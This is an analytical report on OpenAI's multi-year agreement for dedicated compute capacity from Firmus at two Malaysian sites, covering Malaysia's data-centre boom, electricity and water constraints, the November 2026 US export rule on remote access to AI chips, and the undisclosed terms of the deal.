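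OpenAI may need South Korea more for memory chips than for data centres. SK Group said in October 2025 that OpenAI's demand could reach 900,000 memory wafers a month. Jie (2026) reported in *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies* that Altman was looking for memory and money when he returned to Seoul a year later. 김 (2026) reported in *한국이 AI 데이터센터 명당?* that the talks with Samsung and SK were still going on in November.

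Elsewhere in the Asia-Pacific region, OpenAI had mostly signed preliminary agreements. In Japan, it agreed with Hitachi in October 2025 to work on power and cooling equipment for data centres, according to Parvathy S in *OpenAI and Hitachi Signs Agreement to Develop Power and Cooling Solutions*. The agreement did not include a site in Japan. In India, OpenAI was exploring a Stargate site with the conglomerate Reliance in September 2025. It later chose another group, Tata, whose technology company announced in February 2026 that OpenAI would be the first customer of its data-centre business, starting with 100 MW. In Australia, OpenAI signed a memorandum in December 2025 with NextDC, a data-centre company, for a campus in western Sydney.

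### Whether capacity needs to be near users

One reason companies give for putting AI computers close to the people who use them is to reduce delay. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so every 100 kilometres between a user and a data centre adds at least one millisecond to the round trip. The figures below apply that rule to straight-line distances. Real delays are longer because cables take detours and network equipment adds time.

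| User in | Round trip to Kuala Lumpur | Round trip to Los Angeles | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakarta | 12 ms | 145 ms | 133 ms |
| Mumbai | 36 ms | 140 ms | 104 ms |
| Sydney | 66 ms | 121 ms | 55 ms |
| Seoul | 46 ms | 96 ms | 50 ms |

These time savings hardly matter for a typed question, because a chatbot takes seconds to write a full answer and the user waits the extra tenth of a second only once, before the first words appear. They matter more in spoken conversation. People usually leave about 200 milliseconds between speakers, and sending a Jakarta user's words across the Pacific would use up most of that time before the model began to work. Delay is a similar problem for software that completes code as a programmer types.

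AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, fall somewhere between. An agent that sends 200 commands to a computer in Jakarta, waiting for each reply, would finish about 27 seconds sooner if it ran in Kuala Lumpur, which few people would notice on a task that takes an hour. Distance from users makes no difference to training, since nobody is waiting for an answer.

Local rules on data can matter more than speed. OpenAI already lets business customers in South Korea store their data there (data residency). It now plans "inference residency", in which the processors that generate answers are also in the country. Kim expected customers to weigh their need for this against its cost, which suggests that OpenAI will charge more for it.

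A data centre in Malaysia helps only customers in Malaysia and those who accept processing anywhere in the region. It cannot meet a requirement to process data within another country, such as South Korea. Gonzales (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Expands in Malaysia* that the Firmus agreement did not change what OpenAI promises customers about where their data goes.

Differences in working hours are a reason to share capacity across continents. When it is ten in the morning in California, it is one or two in the morning in Kuala Lumpur. Machines in Malaysia that are little used at that hour could serve users in the United States, and American machines could serve users in Malaysia twelve hours later. This matters to a customer with a take-or-pay contract, who pays for capacity even when it is not used. But OpenAI could also serve much of Asia from the United States if it had spare machines there.

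Katti said the Malaysian sites would help OpenAI serve demand "across the region and around the world", according to Pulse 2.0's *Firmus Surpasses 900 MW Contracted Capacity With OpenAI Partnership And Malaysia Expansion*. This broad explanation did not mention latency or data rules. (Katti left the compute role in October and stayed on as an adviser, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation*.) His statement is consistent with OpenAI being short of capacity everywhere and taking it where a supplier could offer it. Being close to users in Southeast Asia helps some products, but it probably wasn't the deciding factor.

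### What many suppliers gain OpenAI, and what they cost it

Using several suppliers mainly gives OpenAI access to more chips and power than any one of them can get. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2026 that supply could meet only about 70% of demand, according to 鲍 and 张. Broadcom, which is developing a processor with OpenAI, warned that land, electricity and finished buildings would determine when capacity became available. Each new supplier brings its own sites and place in the queue for chips. Renting also keeps much of the borrowing off OpenAI's books. Friar said at Davos that the company deliberately worked with partners to protect its balance sheet.

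Having many suppliers also limits the damage if one is late. A long delay in Malaysia would be a crisis for Firmus but only an inconvenience for OpenAI, which has secured about ten times as much capacity in the United States as Firmus has contracted to supply to all its customers.

However, OpenAI has to make its models run well on several kinds of processor, because Amazon's capacity uses its own Trainium chips and TensorWave's uses AMD's. OpenAI also pays indirectly for its suppliers' weaker credit, since a young neocloud borrows at higher rates than Microsoft or Amazon and has to recover the interest from its customers.

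The larger risk is that some suppliers will fail to build. At least 47 large data-centre projects in the United States were delayed, withdrawn or refused approval in 2026, according to *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of Financial Times reporting. The newspaper concluded that AI companies in a hurry for capacity had relied on inexperienced suppliers without adequately checking that they could finance and finish their projects. One example was a US$45 billion contract between OpenAI's rival Anthropic and Nscale, a British neocloud. Anthropic may be able to cancel if Nscale cannot fund its data centre in West Virginia or misses the delivery date. A customer that cancels keeps its money but has to find replacement capacity while other AI companies are also looking for it.

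## Malaysia as a site for AI data centres up to September 2026

Most of Malaysia's new data centres are in Johor, the southern state across a narrow strait from Singapore. Johor had almost none in 2021. The industry grew there largely because Singapore, the region's established hub, had stopped approving new data centres.

### From Singapore to Johor

Singapore attracted data centres because many undersea cables land there and many international companies run their Asian business from the city. By 2020 the industry used about 7% of Singapore's electricity. The country has little land and almost no domestic renewable power, and in 2019 its government paused new data centres. It ended the pause in 2022 but released capacity slowly. In 2023 it awarded about 80 MW to four applicants, and in 2024 it promised at least another 300 MW, which is less than Firmus's planned campus on Batam alone would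 use.

Johor had land and spare electricity, and it is about 25 kilometres from central Singapore. A round trip over that distance through optical fibre takes about a quarter of a millisecond, so a bank in Singapore can use servers in Johor much as if they were in the same city. DC Byte, a market-research firm, put Johor's capacity at about 10 MW in 2021 and 1,300 MW in 2024, though the later figure includes sites that developers had only planned.

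The large American cloud companies also invested in Malaysia. In 2024 Microsoft announced investments of US$2.2 billion, Google US$2 billion and Oracle US$6.5 billion, and Amazon planned to spend US$6.2 billion by 2038. Chinese companies were another important source of demand. US law had stopped them from importing advanced chips since 2022, and they reportedly rented computing capacity in Southeast Asia instead (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*).

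Malaysia has attracted nearly US$100 billion of investment as a data-centre hub since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, the Malaysian Investment Development Authority (MIDA) approved RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion) for 86 data-centre and cloud projects, or 35.2% of all the investment it approved. Companies do not always spend what MIDA approves, and much of what they spend goes on imported chips.

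### How much capacity Malaysia has

On 4 November 2026 Johari Abdul Ghani, the minister for investment, trade and industry, said that Malaysia had 117 data centres with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 MW. This figure must be the most that the sites could draw if their owners finished and filled every one, because total electricity demand in Peninsular Malaysia peaked at about 20,000 MW in 2024.

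Many of the data centres that have signed for electricity may never use it. A Shanghai-based manager who used to run a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators sign for large amounts of electricity before they have customers, to fix the price. The profit from this can exceed the penalty for leaving the power unused. He said that operators may have reserved half of this capacity for Chinese clients, and that up to half of the signed future capacity in Southeast Asia "may not happen" under new US rules. He spoke anonymously and offered no data, but his account would explain why the total signed for exceeds the peninsula's peak demand. Even half of the 23,500 MW would add a very large load to the grid.

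There were also reports that Malaysia had halted new data centres that do not serve AI. MIDA approved 86 data centre and cloud computing projects in nine months, so there was no general halt, but its totals do not separate AI from other uses and so cannot rule out a narrower one. In November 2025, a Johor state official said the state would approve no more data centres in the two lowest industry tiers because they used too much water. The tiers grade how well a site withstands equipment failures, so they are a poor guide to water use. Neither restriction should affect a site that Firmus builds for OpenAI.

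### Electricity and water

Tenaga Nasional (TNB), the national utility, runs the grid in Peninsular Malaysia. A data-centre company signs a supply agreement with TNB that sets its maximum demand, and TNB builds the connection. In July 2025 the average base tariff rose by nearly 14%, to 45.4 sen (about 11 US cents) per kilowatt-hour. The new tariff also put customers connected at the highest voltages, including large data centres, in a separate category.

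A 100 MW site running around the clock uses 876 million kilowatt-hours a year. This would cost about RM400 million (US$98 million) at the average tariff, although the price for a large customer depends on its voltage and hours of use. Firmus estimated for its Australian programme that 100 MW of AI data centres costs about US$3.2 billion to build and equip. A year's electricity therefore equals about 3% of the initial cost, and the 2025 tariff increase equals less than 0.5% of it. A neocloud with expensive chips waiting for a building loses far more money from a late grid connection than from a higher tariff, so Malaysia's main attraction was probably how quickly TNB could supply power.

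Peninsular Malaysia generates more than four-fifths of its electricity from coal and gas. The government has ruled out new coal plants, which leaves gas and solar to meet most of the growth in demand. Electricity generation on the peninsula has recently emitted an average of roughly three-quarters of a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so a 100 MW site would account for about 650,000 tonnes a year.

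Data-centre companies with climate targets can buy renewable power through the Corporate Renewable Energy Supply Scheme (CRESS), which opened in September 2024. Before CRESS, generators sold power to customers through TNB. Under the scheme, a developer builds a solar farm and sells its output directly to a company, and TNB charges a fee per kilowatt-hour to carry the electricity over its grid. The fee started at 25 sen for a steady supply, which normally requires batteries, and 45 sen for supply that varies with the weather. The 45 sen fee alone was more than the average tariff at the time, so early buyers paid extra for clean power.

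DayOne, Firmus's partner on Batam, has signed contracts under CRESS. Contracts like these add solar farms to the grid. A Malaysian solar farm averages about 17% of its rated output over a year, so a company would need almost 600 MW of panels to match the annual consumption of a 100 MW site. Even then, the site would draw mostly on coal and gas at night unless the developer also paid for many batteries.

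Water has been harder to find than electricity. Many data centres evaporate water for cooling, often drawing it from the public supply. In early 2025 the national water regulator, SPAN, said that data centres in Johor and two other states had asked for 808 million litres a day and that it had approved 142 million. Operators have since had to look for recycled water or cooling systems that use less water. Residents of Johor also worry about pylons, noise and the value of their homes. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has said that data centres face strict environmental conditions.

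### US rules on chips in Malaysia

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of advanced AI chips. Its rules also cover machines assembled abroad with US technology, so a server shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia needs the same permission as one shipped from California.

When Firmus announced its contract with OpenAI in September 2026, BIS did not require a licence for every advanced chip sent to Malaysia. The Biden administration had published a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. A licence was still required if the buyer belonged to a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. According to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026), BIS guidance of 31 May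 2026 confirmed that this requirement, which dates from November 2023, applied to such companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world.

The restriction had a large gap because BIS had held since 2009 that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company needed a licence to buy Nvidia's best servers for a data centre in Johor, but it could rent them from someone else without one.

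On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule to close the gap, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. The rule took effect three days later and contains two changes that matter for Malaysia.

An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will use the chips to provide a "significant volume" of computing to companies based in China or the other embargoed countries. BIS will decide applications case by case. A data centre that was already serving such companies has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses videos on a social network, so some Chinese business in Johor can continue.

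Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. With their servers, they would draw roughly 1 MW. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading a Chinese customer's work across several linked sites.

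The other change is that advanced chips now need a licence to enter Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to be transferred within them, because BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. The rule exempts chips for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States if the exporter reports the shipments. Firmus's sites in Singapore, Batam and Malaysia are all in listed countries.

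| Chips for a Malaysian data centre | Licence in September 2026 | Licence from 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer is a US company | No | No, if the exporter reports the shipment |
| Buyer is from another country, such as Australia | No | Yes, unless a US company qualifies as the end user |
| Buyer belongs to a Chinese company | Yes | Yes |
| Data centre gives Chinese companies computing above the threshold | No, if they only rent it | Yes, except for recommender systems |

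### Whether an American customer makes approval easier

American companies that buy their own machines for Malaysia, such as Oracle or Amazon, can use the exemption to keep equipping data centres there without a licence if they stay within the limit on Chinese customers. Firmus is Australian and prepared for its share sale through a Singaporean company, so it cannot use the exemption in its own right. Nvidia's minority shareholding does not make it eligible.

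It is unclear whether having OpenAI as the customer is enough for the exemption to apply. Morrison Foerster read the exemption as covering a US-based "ultimate consignee or end user". US export regulations define an end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses an item. Firmus is a neocloud, so it receives the servers while OpenAI uses them, and each company fits only part of that definition.

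BIS's earlier opinions support treating Firmus as the end user. If a company that rents computing over a network receives no export, it is hard to see how it can be the end user of the chips. But the new rule depends on whose work the machines do, not only on who owns them, at least when the customer is Chinese. It would be odd to ignore an American customer, especially if its contract gives it sole use of the machines. OpenAI would have an even stronger case for being treated as the end user if it bought the chips itself and paid Firmus to house and run them, but it would then lose much of the benefit of renting.

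If OpenAI does not qualify, someone in the supply chain has to apply for a licence. Having a well-known American customer should help the application, since BIS has said it worries that chips will end up with Chinese companies. The application would still take time, and the licence could impose conditions on the site. Firmus had only planned its Malaysian data centres when the rule took effect, so their main equipment will have to comply. The rule exempts some shipments already in transit, but only for 30 days.

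The licence requirement also affects lenders, who may have to seize and sell a neocloud's machines if it defaults. A sale to another operator in Malaysia may now need BIS's permission unless the buyer is American. That shrinks the market in which a lender could sell the used servers.

The rule may change. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advised companies to consider challenging the threshold and the way BIS adds up linked sites. President Trump could also trade away some of his technology measures later. He was leaving for a meeting with Xi Jinping on the day BIS released the rule, and The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, observed that he often takes or threatens such measures before such meetings.

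### Malaysia's own permit rule and its response

Since 14 July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit under its Strategic Trade Act 2010 for anyone who exports US-made high-performance AI chips from the country or moves them through it. The trade ministry, MITI, also reminded companies that they must give at least 30 days' notice before shipping an unlisted item if they know or suspect that someone will misuse it.

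This permit covers chips leaving Malaysia. Firmus would not need one to bring servers in and keep them there, but would need one to move them to Batam when a contract ended. The permit rule also did not cover remote access, because a chip that a Chinese company rents in Johor stays in Malaysia.

Johari said on 18 November that data-centre operators should comply with the new US restrictions. He also asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and how they apply to data centres that serve third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026), which is a neocloud's whole business.

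The United States then blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to China, together with six related companies. Three of the seven have listings in Malaysia, and MITI had MIDA tell data centres not to house or serve any of them. The New York Times had reported that one of them, Speedmatrix, was running Nvidia chips in Johor for the Chinese company Alibaba (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*).

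Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that by 13 November, before BIS had released its rule, bankers were saying that about half of all financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres had stopped. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but had not left, and that projects with mainly Chinese customers would find it hardest to raise money. If he is right, a project for OpenAI should be among the safer ones, and it might even gain if Chinese-backed projects give up their land and grid connections. Firmus would still have to persuade the banks that it could get its chips into the country.

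### Huawei chips for a state AI system

On 7 September 2026, the day before the Firmus announcement, Bloomberg reported that Malaysia was seriously considering Chinese chips for a government project. The RM2 billion (US$494 million) project is meant to give the country more control over national data, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project* reported that Telekom Malaysia, a state-linked company, manages the project and that the chip under review was Huawei's Ascend 910C. Malaysia had not announced a supplier, and *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (Wang, 2026) noted that the number of chips was unclear.

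In May 2025, BIS warned companies that using certain Ascend chips, including the 910C, anywhere in the world risked breaking US export law, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology and without permission. That same month, a Malaysian deputy minister said the country would deploy 3,000 Ascend processors, but her office withdrew the statement a day later. If Malaysia now goes ahead, its government would be the first outside China known to have officially chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones.

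The purchase would make Malaysia somewhat less dependent on the United States. The US government can change the terms on which Malaysia gets Nvidia's chips, and did so in November with three days' notice. Officials might reasonably want the system that holds government records to run on hardware from another country. The sum is also small, at less than 2% of the data-centre and cloud investment that MIDA approved in nine months of 2026. One person familiar with discussions in Anwar's government said that it regarded the choice as purely commercial, according to *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of Bloomberg's report.

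The same purchase could leave Malaysia exposed to both powers. Huawei's chips still lag well behind Nvidia's, and Huawei depends on production that the United States is trying to restrict. Washington could also respond by making American chips harder to get. Under the November rule, the Commerce Department will consider penalties for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule, including import restrictions and further licence requirements. Buying from Huawei would not evade the rule, but an administration that had warned against the purchase might be less willing to grant licences, which would put US$30 billion of investment at some risk for a project worth half a billion.

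The exposure seems the greater of the two. A few thousand Huawei chips could keep a government system running, but they could not replace Nvidia's in data centres whose customers have ordered Nvidia hardware. But avoiding Huawei would not guarantee Malaysia good treatment. The November rule put Malaysia on the same list as Singapore, a close American partner, because of what private companies had allegedly done with Nvidia's chips.

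### What Malaysia gains and gives up

Data centres need few people once their halls are full of servers, although Johor's contractors and equipment suppliers have gained from building them. Google said that its US$2 billion investment would support 26,500 jobs in Malaysia by 2030, but that figure includes many jobs outside its buildings. Firmus's plan for 170 permanent jobs across its three Tasmanian sites gives a better idea of direct employment.

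Tax revenue may also take years to arrive. Malaysia's standard corporate tax rate is 24%, but approved data centres can set an allowance of up to 100% of their capital spending against taxable income. The average project that MIDA approved in 2026 was worth about RM1.4 billion. If all its spending qualified, its owner could earn that much in profit before paying any corporate tax, saving about RM340 million. The owner may be able to claim again if it later replaces its servers.

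The electricity system could be where Malaysia gains most from data centres or where it loses most. Regulators allowed TNB to invest up to RM42.8 billion in the grid between 2025 and 2027, partly to meet demand from data centres. A large customer that uses power day and night helps to pay for lines and substations that everyone shares. If half of the signed capacity is never taken up, TNB will have to spread the cost over fewer customers, and households and factories may pay more. How well they are protected depends on the penalties in TNB's supply agreements, and the Shanghai manager's account suggests that some operators consider those penalties cheap.

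Malaysia gains less from the computing capacity itself than it appears to. As in Melbourne, a contract that reserves the machines for one American company leaves none for local users, and most of the rent goes to a foreign neocloud, its lenders and Nvidia. The location of the servers is therefore not enough to support the claim that Southeast Asia will become a producer of intelligence. Malaysia could ask for more in return, such as a share of each site's capacity for local users or a requirement to pay for new renewable power. It had more bargaining power while developers were competing for its land and electricity than after half the financing deals had stopped.

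## The agreement announced on 8 September 2026

Firmus announced the agreement from Sydney in a short statement that remains the main source for its terms. OpenAI is to take dedicated capacity from two Malaysian sites for several years. Firmus counted seven sites in Australia, Singapore, Indonesia and Malaysia, including these two. Five of the seven were not yet operating, and Firmus aimed to have them ready for service within 24 months, by September 2028.

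Dedicated capacity means OpenAI will have the Malaysian machines to itself. Firmus did not say whether the contract is take-or-pay, although Sean described the company's contracts in general that way.

Firmus also said that having OpenAI as an anchor customer would support new capacity across its platform. The contract probably does little directly to help finance sites outside Malaysia. Lenders to a neocloud usually want first claim on the payments for the machines they financed, as with CoreWeave's loans, so OpenAI's rent for a hall in Malaysia is unlikely to secure a loan in Tasmania. But a famous customer makes it easier to interest investors in the company as a whole. *OpenAI just anchored an Australian company's Malaysian data centres*, an article on the technology site The Next Web, called the contract "the most valuable page in the prospectus" for a stock-exchange listing, which Firmus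 was reportedly due to start discussing with investors the following week.

### What OpenAI will use the machines for

Sachin Katti said the data centres would help OpenAI serve products including ChatGPT, coding tools and the models it sells to other businesses, both in the region and worldwide.

Serving products mostly means inference, but the same machines could also train models. Nico Caprez, an Nvidia vice president quoted by Firmus, said that demand in Asia-Pacific called for data centres designed for "fungible workloads", meaning that the operator can switch machines between different kinds of job. Firmus did not mention any limit on what OpenAI may run. Katti described an intended use, and if OpenAI's needs change before the sites open, it will probably use them for whichever work most lacks computing capacity.

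### What the 900 MW includes

Firmus said its contracted capacity now totals more than 900 MW across all customers, but it did not give the previous total, so nobody outside the companies can work out how much OpenAI added. It also did not specify whether the figure covers only the computers or each entire site.

Besides the 46 MW in operation, Sean counted about 865 MW that Firmus was building or planned to build in the next two years in Tasmania, Batam and Kuala Lumpur, which makes about 911 MW altogether. If he and Firmus were measuring the same thing, customers had signed for almost all of it.

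In that case, the total must include Batam, whose 360 MW would be about two-fifths of it. In June, however, Firmus said it expected customers to commit to capacity at Batam, but did not name any. They may have signed over the summer. Firmus may also have counted capacity for which Nvidia had promised credit support, which would be a looser use of "contracted".

The count of seven sites excludes at least three of Firmus's proposed Australian projects. w.media's *Firmus signs OpenAI as anchor while contracted capacity passes 900 MW* (2026) listed five such projects: St Leonards, Bell Bay and Wesley Vale in Tasmania, and Tailem Bend and Stirling North in South Australia. Of the five sites under development, two are in Malaysia and at least one is in Indonesia, so at most two can be in Australia.

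Some coverage blurred the difference between planned and operating sites. techpartner.news' *Firmus signs OpenAI as anchor customer, expands into Malaysia* (2026) said that Firmus "now operates seven AI factories", then added that only two were live. TNW was more careful, noting that the 900 MW consisted of commitments. It argued that the only test that mattered was whether the five unfinished sites opened within 24 months. That test leaves out whether customers can pay when the machines are ready, and some may be young companies that cannot. It is still reasonable for the Malaysian sites, because OpenAI has so many other suppliers that it can be strict with a late one.

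### What the companies did not publish

Firmus left out most of the terms that an investor or a lender would want to know.

| Term | What Firmus published | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Two sites in Malaysia | Addresses and the owners of the land and buildings |
| Size | More than 900 MW for all customers together | OpenAI's share, in megawatts or processors |
| Length | "Multi-year" | The number of years and any right to extend |
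| Start | Five sites, including those in Malaysia, due within 24 months | A date for either Malaysian site |
| Price | Nothing | The total, the rate and any payment in advance |
| Delay | Nothing | Compensation and OpenAI's right to cancel |

Firmus declined to comment on the price and OpenAI did not immediately respond to questions about it, according to Reuters' *Nvidia-backed Firmus signs deal with OpenAI for Malaysia data centre capacity*. TNW remarked that until one of the companies discloses a value, the size of the deal is "a megawatt figure rather than a revenue one". However, the only megawatt figure covers all of Firmus's customers. Subtracting Batam and the 84 MW planned for Launceston from Sean's 865 MW gives a rough ceiling of about 420 MW for OpenAI's two sites and any others.

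Firmus had done nearly the opposite in March, when it published the number of processors in its Melbourne contract but not the customer's name. Customers probably decide much of what is disclosed, but OpenAI does not always keep the size of its contracts secret. The press reported the capacity in megawatts and the length of OpenAI's later contract with TensorWave.

The missing terms on delay may matter more than the missing price. A high price is worth little to Firmus if OpenAI can cancel when a site is a few months late, and a lender would want to know how long a delay the contract allows. The 24-month target does not show this because it covers five sites at once. Firmus could meet it by opening one Malaysian site in 2027 and the other in the late summer of 2028. OpenAI's contract may also set different dates from the ones Firmus gave the public.

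Sean later said the Malaysian sites were in Kuala Lumpur, by which he may have meant the wider urban area around the capital. If he is right, the sites are outside Johor, where most of the recent building has taken place. Firmus would still depend on the national utility, TNB, for its grid connection, but it would avoid Johor's own restrictions on data centres.

It is unclear who will own the buildings. Firmus called both locations "Firmus AI Factory sites", but it uses similar language for Melbourne, where its machines are in a hall owned by CDC. In Batam it is working with DayOne. Using a Malaysian landlord's buildings would save Firmus much of the construction cost, but OpenAI's capacity would depend on another company finishing on time.

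### Whether OpenAI had signed

Firmus announced a "strategic partnership" under which OpenAI "will contract" capacity and "will become" an anchor customer, but its statement did not use the word "signed". Gonzales wrote that OpenAI had signed an agreement, as did Wang (2026) in *OpenAI taps Firmus for Malaysia data center capacity*, and w.media and techpartner.news also used the word. All four published within about a day of the announcement and probably worked from the same text, so their shared wording adds little evidence that an agreement had been signed. Reuters attributed the word to Firmus and had contacted both companies, which gives its version somewhat more weight.

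"Strategic partnership" has no fixed legal meaning, and companies use it both for binding contracts and for agreements to keep talking. Read literally, "will contract" puts the contract in the future. That would fit a framework like OpenAI's agreement with CoreWeave, under which OpenAI placed its order months later. If the Firmus deal works the same way and OpenAI had not yet placed an order, OpenAI may have owed Firmus nothing on the day of the announcement.

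But Firmus also counted the OpenAI deal in its contracted capacity, which it said "now stands at" more than 900 MW. It could hardly have done so if OpenAI had only promised to discuss a deal. In the same statement, Firmus used more tentative language for a plan that was still uncertain, saying that it "intends" to set up a programme for Australian researchers and calling the programme "proposed". It did not describe the OpenAI deal that way, or call it a memorandum or a letter of intent, the term OpenAI and Nvidia had used for their 10-gigawatt plan.

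The listing gave Firmus a motive to present the deal as firmer than it was, because a contract with OpenAI would attract investors. It also gave the company a reason to be accurate. Firmus was preparing a prospectus for its share sale, and Australian law makes a company and its directors liable for misleading statements in one. Announcing a contract in September and then having to describe it as a mere intention a few weeks later would have been embarrassing and possibly expensive.

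According to Sean, the offer document reportedly put future contracts at US$72.8 billion, while the directors' letter in Firmus's annual accounts gave US$19.4 billion for contracts with large technology companies. The US$25 billion to US$30 billion that Firmus expected from younger AI companies at Batam could explain about half of the difference. Contracts signed after the financial year ended in June, perhaps including OpenAI's, could explain some of the rest. Neither total shows what OpenAI alone has to pay, or on what conditions.

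By October the press was treating the contract as settled. Information Age's *Australian data centre company Firmus scraps ASX float* (2026) described OpenAI and Meta as signed clients. It also said that Firmus rents its chips to both, but Firmus could not yet have been renting the Malaysian capacity to OpenAI, because neither site had opened.

OpenAI had probably signed a binding agreement by 8 September, though perhaps only a framework. The amount it had committed to pay is much less certain. Even a binding order might depend on Firmus raising the money, securing electricity or getting its processors into Malaysia. OpenAI would have good reason to insist on such conditions, because Firmus had only 46 MW in operation.

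### Whether Asia-Pacific becomes a "producer of intelligence"

Tim Rosenfield, Firmus's co-chief executive, said the deal marked the moment when Asia-Pacific became "a producer of intelligence, not just a consumer of it". TNW objected that the important parts come from elsewhere. Nvidia supplies both the processors (its Vera Rubin systems) and the DSX platform that Firmus will use to fit them into a data centre. The demand comes from OpenAI, whose users are all over the world. Malaysia provides land, power and a connection to the grid. TNW accepted that this was a real economic gain, but called it "a new position in somebody else's supply chain".

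Firmus makes its HyperCubes, prefabricated units that combine liquid cooling, mechanical systems and electrical supply, in regional New South Wales, Australia, and will ship them to Malaysia. TNW considered this more interesting than the slogan, because it means that Australia exports manufactured goods each time Firmus builds abroad. Firmus has been expanding this side of its business, and recently agreed to pay A$300 million for Benmax's fabrication, design and projects businesses, according to w.media. Firmus expects that making more of the parts itself will let it build faster and produce tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, at a lower cost, but it did not publish figures for either.

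Rosenfield's claim is true in a narrow sense. Firmus describes its business as "energy in and tokens out", and the machines in Malaysia will compute answers to users' questions. Some of those answers will go to people outside the region, so the region will be exporting them. In trade statistics, a country that assembles phones counts as an exporter of phones, even if a foreign company designed them and takes most of the profit, and one could count tokens the same way.

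Another argument for Rosenfield's view, which TNW did not consider, is that Taiwanese factories make Nvidia's most advanced processors and South Korean companies supply much of the memory. Asia-Pacific therefore contributes far more to the machines than land and electricity, but it was doing so long before September 2026. Chinese companies were also already developing their own models, and Microsoft and Google had announced large investments in Malaysian data centres in 2024. If any of this makes the region a producer of intelligence, it became one before the Firmus contract.

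TNW's objection is stronger on control. OpenAI will decide which models run in Malaysia, who may use them and what they cost, and it can switch to another supplier when the contract ends. Firmus and its Malaysian suppliers will have little say in these decisions. TNW noted that Firmus had been in a similar position as a Bitcoin miner, and called its present work "the same business with a different buyer". The comparison is a little unfair, since an AI data centre is much harder to build and run than a Bitcoin mine, but in both cases Firmus uses electricity to make a digital product whose value depends on people elsewhere.

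### The Australian AI Access Program

Firmus announced that it intends to set up an Australian AI Access Program for "eligible researchers and organisations" that apply AI to matters of national and regional importance. It expects the program to cover science, education, agriculture, energy and resource efficiency, and climate resilience. techpartner.news understood this to mean access to computing capacity, but Firmus wrote only of support and "practical access to AI", which could also mean training or credits for using someone else's models.

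TNW noted that Firmus had not given a budget, an amount of capacity or a start date. It is unclear whether Firmus has since set any of these. The withdrawal of the share offer in October left Firmus looking for money to finish sites it had already promised to paying customers, and a programme for researchers would be easy to postpone.

The access programme would make up for some of the Melbourne capacity that Firmus first intended for Australian users and then rented to Meta, but its terms are so far much vaguer.

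Firmus may also have trouble finding the machines. The capacity OpenAI has contracted in Malaysia is reserved for OpenAI, and if customers have signed for more than 900 of the 911 MW Sean counted, no more than about 11 MW is left across all seven sites. Setting aside 1% of the planned Launceston site would use about US$27 million of buildings and equipment, at the cost per megawatt Firmus has estimated for its Australian programme. This is about half of the company's revenue in the year to June 2026.

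## The planned hardware and the likely size of the contract

Firmus plans to fill its Malaysian data centres with Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 linked processors. The companies have not disclosed the number of racks or the price, but the power each rack needs and figures for Firmus's other sites allow a rough estimate of both.

### The Vera Rubin NVL72 rack

Each rack contains 72 Rubin GPUs, which do most of the calculation, and 36 Vera CPUs, general-purpose processors that supply them with data. According to Nvidia, each GPU has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, or 20.7 terabytes per rack. The CPUs add as much as 54 terabytes of slower memory.

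The largest AI models do not fit on one GPU. A model with 10 trillion parameters, the numbers set during training, takes up 5 terabytes even if each parameter is stored in only four bits. At least 18 Rubin GPUs have to share it and constantly exchange results. NVLink, Nvidia's connection between GPUs, lets all 72 GPUs in a rack exchange data at 3 terabytes per second each. Nvidia puts so many GPUs in one rack because the network between racks is only about a seventh as fast.

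By November 2026, Nvidia had lowered some of these specifications from the preliminary figures in a June datasheet. Each GPU's memory speed fell from 22 to 19.2 terabytes per second, and its NVLink speed fell from 3.6 to 3 terabytes per second. Memory speed matters to OpenAI because a chatbot reads much of its model from memory for every piece of text it writes, so memory often limits the chatbot's speed more than arithmetic does.

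Nvidia claims the planned hardware can produce up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB200 NVL72, an earlier rack. That comparison uses one model, Kimi K2 Thinking, with long prompts. Firmus's Melbourne site has GB300 processors, which are newer than the GB200, so the improvement over its existing machines should be smaller.

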